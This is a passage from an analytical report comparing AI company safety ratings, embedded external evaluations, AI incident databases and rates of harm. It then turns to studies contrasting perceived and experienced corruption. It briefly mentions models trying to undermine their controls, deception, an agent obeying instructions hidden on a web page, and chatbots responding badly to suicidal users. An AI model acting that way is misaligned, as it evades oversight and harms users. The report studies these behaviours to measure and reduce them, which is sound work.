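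If reviewers weighted all nine indicators in the domain equally, the incidents indicator would make up 1/9 of the domain grade and 1/54 of the overall score, or just under 2%. Improving from an F to an A on incidents would then raise a company's overall score by about 0.07. Since there are no fixed weights, a reviewer could also ignore the incidents or base the whole domain grade on them. If every reviewer based the domain grade on incidents alone, they would count for a sixth of the overall score, which is the maximum possible.

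Incidents seem to have lowered xAI's grade a lot. On one collection of safety benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, xAI's model scored better than Google DeepMind's, averaging 47.1 against 57.7 (lower is better). Yet xAI got an F for current harms, while Google DeepMind got a C. The reviewers criticised xAI because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce an enormous number of sexualised images of real people, including children.

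Anthropic got the best grade in the domain, a B-, even though its entry includes the alleged use of its Claude model in the deadly strike on the Iranian school. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements" but credited it for its benchmark results and for refusing to allow some uses, such as domestic surveillance.

### Why Meta can beat Google DeepMind

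Other ratings use narrower or different evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. A safety framework is a company's policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models, and may say when the company would pause development.

The team used 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk that the company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. The team scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave lower scores for phrases like "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework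 on every criterion would get 54%.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can look up a score and dispute it. It also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. SaferAI's advice may have led to a good framework, but a framework that follows the rater's own ideas is also likely to score well on the rater's checklist.

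AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), who says he is worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe. He listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and used public information to score seven companies on them. He announced the last version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing. He saw the site mostly as a collection of information, and he stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

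The ratings disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind:

| Rating | What it scores | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI | Commitments in the published framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety actions, according to public information | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | Six domains, by expert judgement | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | Published frameworks, by expert judgement | C | C- |

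Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary language. They gave no credit for anything outside the frameworks, such as research. AI Lab Watch gave credit for a much wider range of activity, and Meta had done little of it. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% for planning in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon, and 13% and 0% for sharing information about risks.

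Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement each other because they measure different aspects of safety practice. Under a California law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so it's useful to know exactly what each framework commits a company to. Someone deciding where to work would care more about what the company does. A company that makes strong promises but does little deserves a different kind of scrutiny from one that does a lot of safety research but promises nothing. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), despite having committed to share such results.

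But "they measure different things" can excuse almost any disagreement. The Future of Life Institute's grades on safety frameworks offer a partial check, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left the scoring to its own reviewers. They put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta, whereas SaferAI had put Meta ahead by one percentage point. Both companies updated their frameworks between the two assessments, which might explain the change. SaferAI's gap may also be too small to need explaining. With equal weights, moving three of the 65 criteria from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) would add slightly more than one point to a company's score. The fifteen-point gap in AI Lab Watch is much harder to attribute to noise.

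None of these ratings can assess hidden practices well. Stelling and colleagues say their method may underrate a company with good internal practices but little documentation, and overrate one that writes detailed promises and doesn't keep them. Averaging the ratings wouldn't solve this, because they all depend heavily on public documents.

### What experience data about a company would look like

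For a company, experience data would be evidence of what happened there, including failures that never reached the public. Companies sometimes disclose incidents, as Alibaba's researchers and Anthropic have done. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Until laws require all companies to report incidents, a list of voluntary disclosures will make the most open companies look the most dangerous.

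Staff can disclose what their employer would rather not. For example, published policies would not have revealed the account of the twelve OpenAI employees in the Tumbler Ridge case. However, only Anthropic and OpenAI among the nine companies have published a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. An absence of complaints may therefore mean that a company is well run or that its staff are afraid to speak.

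The third source is outside evaluators who work inside the company. Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught several recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only company staff are using it, and the risk also depends on factors such as whether the company monitors every use. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from this kind of access, but its argument seems right to the extent that testing a finished model can't detect what an earlier version did.

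In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Sizov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

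Redactions greatly limited the evidence in an early report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the categories announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms which evidence was missing.

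Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. For the public, that judgement is still a kind of expert opinion, although it comes from experts who have seen far more than the index's reviewers.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of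 its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme fell short of the promise.

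A harsher critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they matter less to its value as a source, since its reports clearly contain information that a panel working from public documents would lack.

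Inside access doesn't yet allow a fair comparison of companies, because most of the nine companies in the index have no similar arrangement and the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI differ.

### Do the grades predict incidents?

No published study appears to have tested whether companies with better safety grades go on to have fewer or less serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between companies could substantially improve safety, which assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk, but they don't test that assumption.

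A proper test would compare the grades from one edition with incidents over the next year or two, adjusting for how much people used each company's products. It would have to exclude the current harms domain, which now includes past incidents. With only nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and incidents would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. No test on ordinary incidents could establish whether the existential safety grades are accurate.

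The index's ranking of xAI isn't encouraging. In the December 2025 edition, xAI ranked fourth, ahead of Meta. Within about a month it faced a scandal over Grok, which by one estimate produced around three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. In the next edition xAI fell to seventh. SaferAI had given xAI 5% for its planned safeguards, which it calls "risk treatment", the lowest score of the twelve companies. That looks like a better prediction, but SaferAI was scoring plans for preventing catastrophes rather than this kind of harm, so it may have been luck.

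## What does a count of AI incidents measure?

Checking safety grades against incidents requires a good incident count. Neither of the two best-known public counts is close to the actual number of harms, and either can rise in a year when AI becomes safer to use.

### The main databases

Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them, but a small group sends in most of them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by about spring 2026. Most contributors submit whatever articles about incidents they happen to read.

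An event qualifies if it is specific, an AI system helped cause it, it harmed or nearly harmed someone or something, and at least one source supports it. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It is a near miss if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out most service outages, failed benchmark tests and wrong answers that nobody acted on.

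Editors file all the articles about one event under a single incident number, and they normally file a later lawsuit or recall there too. Deciding where an event ends is harder. A scam campaign with thousands of victims may be one incident, but a victim whose case has its own date, place and consequences may get a separate record. The total therefore counts events of very different sizes equally, so a few names skipped at a graduation add as much to it as an air strike.

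The database held just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, the total had roughly doubled. The incident numbers in Atherton's quarterly roundups imply that editors added 101, 108, 109 and 148 records in the last four quarters. But Atherton notes that some incidents surfaced late or waited a long time for an editor, so these figures don't show when the harms happened.

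The OECD monitor is automated and uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article individually, and the event gets the most common label.

To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. But the software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A crash, a lawsuit a year later and the eventual verdict could therefore count as three incidents. The method also changed in November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying older entries, so comparisons across that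 date may be unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries in 2026, but 5,312 of them, more than a third, were hazards, which involved no actual harm.

A third database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also relies on people to submit and review incidents. Its definition of an incident begins with "a sudden known or unknown event", as quoted by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They combined AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database to study 499 incidents involving generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). They left out the OECD monitor because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly.

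### How a harm gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass through before a database counts it. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Suppose this model denies a loan to a shopkeeper who would have repaid it.

Before a harm can be counted as an AI incident, somebody has to detect it. A shopkeeper who is refused a bank loan knows about the refusal but can't see that reliable borrowers nearby are being refused too. Harms that slightly worsen many people's chances tend to go undetected, as do gradual changes such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Somebody then has to attribute the harm to AI, but the bank's letter may mention only its lending criteria. Scams also go uncounted if the victims never learn that a voice was fake.

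Then someone has to record the harm and keep the record. If the bank replaces the model and deletes the old scores, nobody can show the pattern. Harms in unregulated industries can drop out at this stage, because companies there may not have to keep records. Next, someone has to disclose the harm. The bank has no reason to publicise the problem, and the shopkeeper may not be able to afford a lawyer. Li and colleagues expect the same lack of disclosure for flaws that companies find while testing their own products and for staff's secret use of AI at work.

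A published story still has to reach the database, a stage called capture. A contributor who reads mainly English may never see an article in a small local paper. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says incident databases depend on volunteers and inconsistent donations, so their capacity is limited too. Finally, the report has to fall within the database's scope. If a university study shows that the model treats certain postcodes unfairly but identifies no particular case, the AI Incident Database would normally file it as an "issue" rather than an incident.

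These losses compound across the six stages. If half of all harms of some kind get through each stage, only one in 64 ends up in the database. Serious crashes involving driverless taxis are much more likely to be recorded, since they happen in public and regulators investigate them. If 90% get through each stage, the database will contain 53% of them and will overstate their number relative to the other harm by a factor of 34.

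### Why slow harms go missing

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Where a report gave enough detail, they assigned the incident one main harm to the individual child. Sexualisation (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131) made up a third of the total. They classed only 79 incidents as addiction or compulsive use and none as desensitisation, although it had its own category.

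Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking shows which harms get reported, not which are more common. A fake nude image has a date and a victim, and often leads to a complaint that a journalist can write about, but there is no event to report when a child gradually comes to prefer a chatbot to friends. In a 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI companions. If one in a thousand of those users became dependent, there would be roughly 10,000 cases in the US alone.

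Incident data include some slow harms, but only because they end suddenly. A 14-year-old boy had a relationship with a Character.AI persona for several months before he died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as loss of life. If he had become isolated and depressed but survived, the data would probably not include his case.

The study's sources are mostly in English, and none of the incidents includes a child's own account. The coders agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong in each case, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. They scored 0.73 on the type of harm. Even with better coding, the data would still leave out harms that nobody reported, and that omission is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check experts' rankings of risks against incident data.

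### Three reasons a count can rise

An increase in recorded incidents can mean that people use AI more, that each use has become more harmful, or that more of the harms get reported. The three factors multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

Suppose that the count triples in a year while use quadruples and the share of harms that get reported rises by half. Then 3 = 4 × *h* × 1.5, where *h* is the change in harm per use, so *h* is 0.5. Harm per use has halved. Here is the same example with invented numbers:

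| | First year | Second year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million | ×4 |
| Harm per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | ×0.5 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | ×2 |
| Share reported | 10% | 15% | ×1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 | ×3 |

The number of people harmed has doubled to 2,000, while the risk per use has halved to 1 in 2,000, and the tripled incident count shows neither change. A regulator deciding how much help victims need should look at the number of people harmed, while someone deciding whether to use the product should care more about the risk per use.

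The equation is true by definition, so we can't use it alone to work out which factor changed. If the share reported had instead fallen from 10% to 5%, the same 300 records would mean 6,000 harms, and harm per use would have risen by half. Researchers can often roughly estimate use, but they rarely know what share of harms gets reported. Duplicates also inflate the count, since a harm that appears in a database three times is counted as three harms.

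Harm per use can also change because people start using AI for different things. If millions of new users only ask for recipes, harm per use will fall even if the chatbot remains just as dangerous for a suicidal teenager.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, despite seeming to get more media attention. Measuring incidents as a share of AI news roughly adjusts for the media's interest in AI, but not for how much people use it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. These changes don't show whether a harm has become more or less common, since a theme can lose coverage because the harm has become rare or because it is no longer news.

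### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate exposure from harm by studying one type of harm at a time. An analyst starts with a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For driverless cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. The analyst therefore has to choose a denominator before looking at any incidents.

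The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. The framework has four tiers of evidence. The best is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics. If those are missing too, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. In the last tier, where the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Confidence in the final result depends on the weaker of the two estimates.

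Comparing the trends gives one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish a trend, the answer is "unclassifiable". The names can mislead, because "mitigating" covers cases where total harm is rising fast, as in the invented example above.

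Constant errors cancel out when you compare two periods. If a source misses 90% of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is still right. But if it misses 90% in one year and 80% in the next, the count will double even if the number of cases hasn't changed.

The framework still relies on expert judgement, which in the third tier turns an experience measure into a perception measure. Even with better evidence, the analyst has to decide how uncertain each estimate is, and Mengesha and colleagues offer no formal method for that. But readers can see where the analyst used judgement and try a different number.

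### Chatbots and self-harm

The team's main case study is about conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The team asked in how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching records and estimated how many harmful conversations each one represented. For 2024 it found two records, each about one person's suicide, so the harm count was two. For 2025 it found 12, with a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025.

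Almost all of this increase came from two of the 12 records. One was based on a statement from OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. The OpenAI figure measures exposure, or how many people raise the subject, rather than how often the chatbot responded badly. Of the remaining ten records, six were about individuals, three about safety tests and one about a warning from the American Psychological Association. If we count only records about individuals, the number rose from two to six.

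The OECD monitor produced 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw count rose almost tenfold, but there were too few real cases to establish a trend.

The team therefore built its main estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team used data on ChatGPT's users and its share of web traffic to estimate that the number of people in the US using any chatbot each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% to all of them gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

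The team estimated the share of bad responses from OpenAI's test results for successive models. It assumed that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| With a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | ×0.56 |

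Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating", with medium confidence. They then ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be off by about a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave "mitigating" a 58.6% chance, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

The apparent improvement depends entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, which the team applied to every other company's chatbots. If those chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the true share for 2025 is higher than 33%. The tests also used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones, though this would matter less for the trend if it affected both years equally. Teenagers are also a concern, because most of the well-known suicide cases involve them and many use companion apps designed to agree with their users. The team had no comparable data for those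 apps.

If the estimates are roughly right, the AI Incident Database recorded about one in a million of these bad conversations in each year. Its editors aren't at fault, since most of the conversations are private and don't lead to a known injury. But we can't infer from changes in such a small sample whether chatbots are getting safer.

### Where the method works better

US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving property damage rather than injury. They estimated that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

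The mileage for 2025 is the weak point because the team had figures only for Waymo. It scaled them up to the whole industry using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. The 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, which isn't the same as its share of miles. But the conclusion is the same with either estimate. With 68%, the industry drove about 137 million miles in 2025 and had 7.5 incidents per million miles, and with 49% the rate is about 4.4, both well below 9.4.

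Deliberate harm is much harder to track. The team tried to classify deepfake scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies, but labeled both "unclassifiable". Attackers don't say how often they try, and targets rarely report failed attempts.

### Dividing all incidents by all usage

Insurers would like a risk measure for AI as a whole, similar to deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to build one from public data for 2023 to 2025.

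The incident index combined four sources: generative AI records from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the moderation and abuse reports of OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combined user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and company spending on AI models, which counted double. Over the two years, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

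The result doesn't depend on any one source. When the team left out each source in turn, the ratio in 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two sources. The exception relied only on the companies' reports, which contain very little data for 2023.

These checks can't remove a bias that most of the sources share. The ratio depends on both harm per use and the share of incidents that get reported, and Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If the share reported had fallen by 80% across all the sources, that would explain the entire apparent improvement in safety. A fall that large seems implausible, but a smaller one could explain much of the result.

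The sources also measure different things. A lawsuit alleges harm, while a banned account may mean that a company prevented it. Companies that invest more in detecting abuse will report more of it. Newer models also process much more text to answer the same question, which can make usage appear to grow faster than it has. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the validity of their incident index weak.

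Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation measures and reports rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the number per message fell by only about 12%. This comparison covers one year instead of two, and better detection may have raised the number of reports, but the result is still a reason not to take the 80% figure literally.

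The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, produced the analysis. But the company also warns that the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. The index can't show this because it doesn't weight incidents by severity. An insurer could see claims per use fall by 80% and still lose money if the average claim became ten times as large.

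### What companies will have to report

New laws will require companies to report some incidents to governments, but the public will see few of the details. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the main rules, and California's Office of Emergency Services is the recipient named in that state's law:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
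| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state |

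A high-risk system is one used in an area such as hiring or medical care, where mistakes can seriously affect people's safety or rights. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, gives the state deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. It adds that a similar law takes effect in Illinois at the start of 2027.

The EU rules cover far more companies than the state laws. But reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. Neither state law requires companies to disclose incidents to the public, although SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The thresholds also exclude most of the incidents now in the databases. A $14,000 deepfake scam like the one in Guelph would be far too small to report under either state law. Loss-of-control reports could be more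 useful as early warnings of larger disasters, but there may be very few of them.

Confidential reports could at least help regulators find out why incidents happen. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack the evidence needed to do this, such as logs of what an AI agent did and the reasoning it wrote down beforehand. If an agent sends private data to a stranger, the logs might show whether it misunderstood its user or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden on a web page. Companies are reluctant to publish such logs because the logs can contain sensitive information, but they could show them to an investigator.

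The laws will also change how likely an incident is to be reported. Regulators will probably receive more reports in the first years just because companies now have to send them, and it will take several years under stable rules before anyone can learn much about safety from the trend. This will be even harder for outside researchers unless governments publish more than the laws require. Mengesha and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for driverless cars because the US government publishes the individual crash reports.

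## Do perceptions of corruption and democracy match experience and records?

AI incident records are too incomplete to be a good test of experts' beliefs about AI. For corruption, surveys in many countries ask people whether an official has recently wanted a bribe from them. Researchers have compared the answers with corruption indices, experts' guesses and the same people's opinions of their governments. Agreement ranges from close in Europe to undetectable in a study of eight African cities.

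### Does bribery predict a country's reputation?

If corruption indices work, countries where officials demand more bribes should have worse scores. Donchev and Ujhelyi (2013) tested this in *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?*, using an international survey of crime victims from 2000. Respondents reported whether any government official had requested or expected a bribe in the past year. On average, 10.4% said yes, ranging from 0.1% in the UK to 36% in Uganda.

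Donchev and Ujhelyi compared these figures with the World Bank's Control of Corruption index, which combines ratings from experts, businesses and the public. Across 43 countries, bribery alone explained 60% of the variation in the index, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77. They then compared countries that were alike in other ways:

| What the comparison holds constant | Rise in perceived corruption with 10 percentage points more bribery (in standard deviations) |
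| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Legal tradition, colonial history, religion, ethnic diversity and resource exports | 0.49 |
| All of these and income per person | −0.01 |
| All of these, democracy and federalism | 0.07 |

The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among countries with similar incomes, bribery made hardly any difference to the index. For example, Latvia and Ukraine had almost the same share of bribery victims, but Ukraine's perceived corruption was nearly a standard deviation higher. Latvia was richer and had more Protestants, and both higher income and a larger Protestant share were associated with lower perceived corruption at the same level of bribery. Donchev and Ujhelyi found a similar pattern using a survey that asked 5,193 firms in 58 countries what share of revenue firms like theirs paid to officials.

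The 0.77 correlation is fairly high, and it is the relevant figure for guessing a country's bribery rate from its score alone. The later rows of the table show whether the score adds anything for someone who already knows the country's income. But higher income may itself reduce corruption. If poor countries really have more corruption of every kind, holding income constant removes much of the true difference along with any bias. The table therefore doesn't establish that the index mostly measures wealth.

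Donchev and Ujhelyi don't make strong claims about causes, and they assume that a single number can capture how corrupt a country is. Rich countries' better scores on the index could be accurate if fewer of their ministers embezzle, which a question about bribes doesn't measure.

Researchers also found that large countries were rated as more corrupt than small ones with the same rate of bribery. Raters may be responding to the number of corrupt acts they hear about instead of the share of people affected. They could make the same mistake about an AI company with many users.

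### What people learn from paying a bribe

Donchev and Ujhelyi compared individual people's beliefs about bribery with their experiences of it in 21 countries. 84% of people thought at least one group on a list of officials, doctors, teachers and others was likely to want a bribe, while 18% had been asked for one in the past year. The correlation between a person's experience and the number of groups they suspected was only 0.09.

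This is weaker evidence against the accuracy of perceptions than it seems. One person's dealings with officials over 12 months are a tiny sample of those in the whole country, so one bribe demand should only slightly change a sensible person's view of how common bribery is. If everyone in a country correctly believed that 18% of people face bribe demands, those who had faced one would give the same answer as those who hadn't.

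Gutmann, Padovano and Voigt (2019), in *Perception vs. Experience*, made the same comparison with far more data, covering 184,018 people in 109 countries between 2006 and 2016. They included only people whose household had dealt with a public body in the past year, since nobody else could have paid a bribe. Respondents rated the corruption of institutions such as the police and parliament, and the team converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 100. People whose household had paid a bribe rated corruption about 10 points higher than others, and just under 5 points higher than others in the same country and year. Paying bribes to several institutions made little further difference.

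Some of the country averages are hard to reconcile:

| Country | Respondents whose household paid a bribe | Perceived corruption (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 2% | 30 |
| United States | 3% | 61 |
| South Korea | 3% | 62 |
| Japan | 22% | 64 |
| Rwanda | 50% | 44 |
| Cambodia | 84% | 57 |
| Liberia | 88% | 71 |

(The middle column counts people who refused to answer as having paid.) Americans perceived much more corruption than Rwandans, although Rwandans were more than ten times as likely to report paying a bribe.

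Press freedom may be part of the reason. At the same level of bribery, perceived corruption was about 20 points higher in countries with the freest media than in those with the least free. Gutmann and colleagues suggest that free media expose corruption, though people in countries without them may also be wary of criticising the government to a stranger. Perceived corruption was about half a point lower for each extra percentage point of economic growth, which suggests that people are more forgiving of governments in good times.

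Estimates of these biases differ between studies, so researchers can't measure them once and subtract them. Donchev and Ujhelyi found that democracies are perceived as less corrupt than their bribery rates would predict, while Gutmann and colleagues found that they are perceived as more corrupt. Women perceived more corruption than men in the 109 countries, but less than men in a study of Indonesian villages.

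### Experts' guesses about eight African cities

The public may not judge national corruption very well, but many indices rely mainly on experts. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2006) tested experts directly in *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?* (published in English in 2010 as *Are international databases on corruption reliable?*). Between 2001 and 2003, statisticians asked 35,534 adults in eight African cities whether they had personally been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. The team also asked 348 researchers, development workers, senior officials and others to choose one of the countries and guess what percentage of respondents in its surveyed city had said yes.

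| Country | People who said yes | Experts' average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 16.5% | 58.2% |
| Madagascar | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Mali | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Niger | 8.2% | 53.4% |
| Senegal | 10.8% | 50.8% |
| Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Average | 13.1% | 52.3% |

The average guess was four times too high, and 94% of the experts overestimated. They also ranked Togo as the most corrupt country and Burkina Faso as the least, although people in Togo's capital reported considerably less corruption than people in Burkina Faso's. The correlation between the guesses and the survey results was −0.13. The guesses' correlation with the World Bank's index was much higher, at 0.67 once both scales run in the same direction.

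The ranking result is weak evidence because it covers only eight countries. The standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.76 to 0.63, so the experts may have been reasonably good at ranking countries in general. The true rates were also close together, which made the countries hard to rank. The evidence for the fourfold error in the level is much stronger, since the error appeared to some degree in every country and among nearly all the experts.

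The experts were partly right. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud point out that 13% is a high rate of bribery, compared with 2–6% in similar surveys in Peru and Ecuador. The experts apparently knew that bribery was common but couldn't accurately estimate the percentage. That is a discouraging precedent for surveys that ask AI experts to express their worry about a risk as a percentage.

Expertise helped only a little. People who said they knew governance well guessed about six points lower than others, which was closer to the truth. But those who said they knew the country well guessed about six points higher, and those who claimed both kinds of knowledge were no more accurate than those who claimed neither. Political views also mattered. Experts who thought the country had too many civil servants overestimated by about seven points more than those who didn't.

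### Missing gravel in Indonesia

Surveys about bribes still depend on what people are willing to say. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) compared beliefs with physical evidence from the Indonesian road projects mentioned earlier. In 477 villages on Java, engineers dug ten holes in each new road to measure the rock, sand and gravel, while surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken also had four test roads built to measure how much material is normally lost. On average, about 24% of the money villages reported spending was missing.

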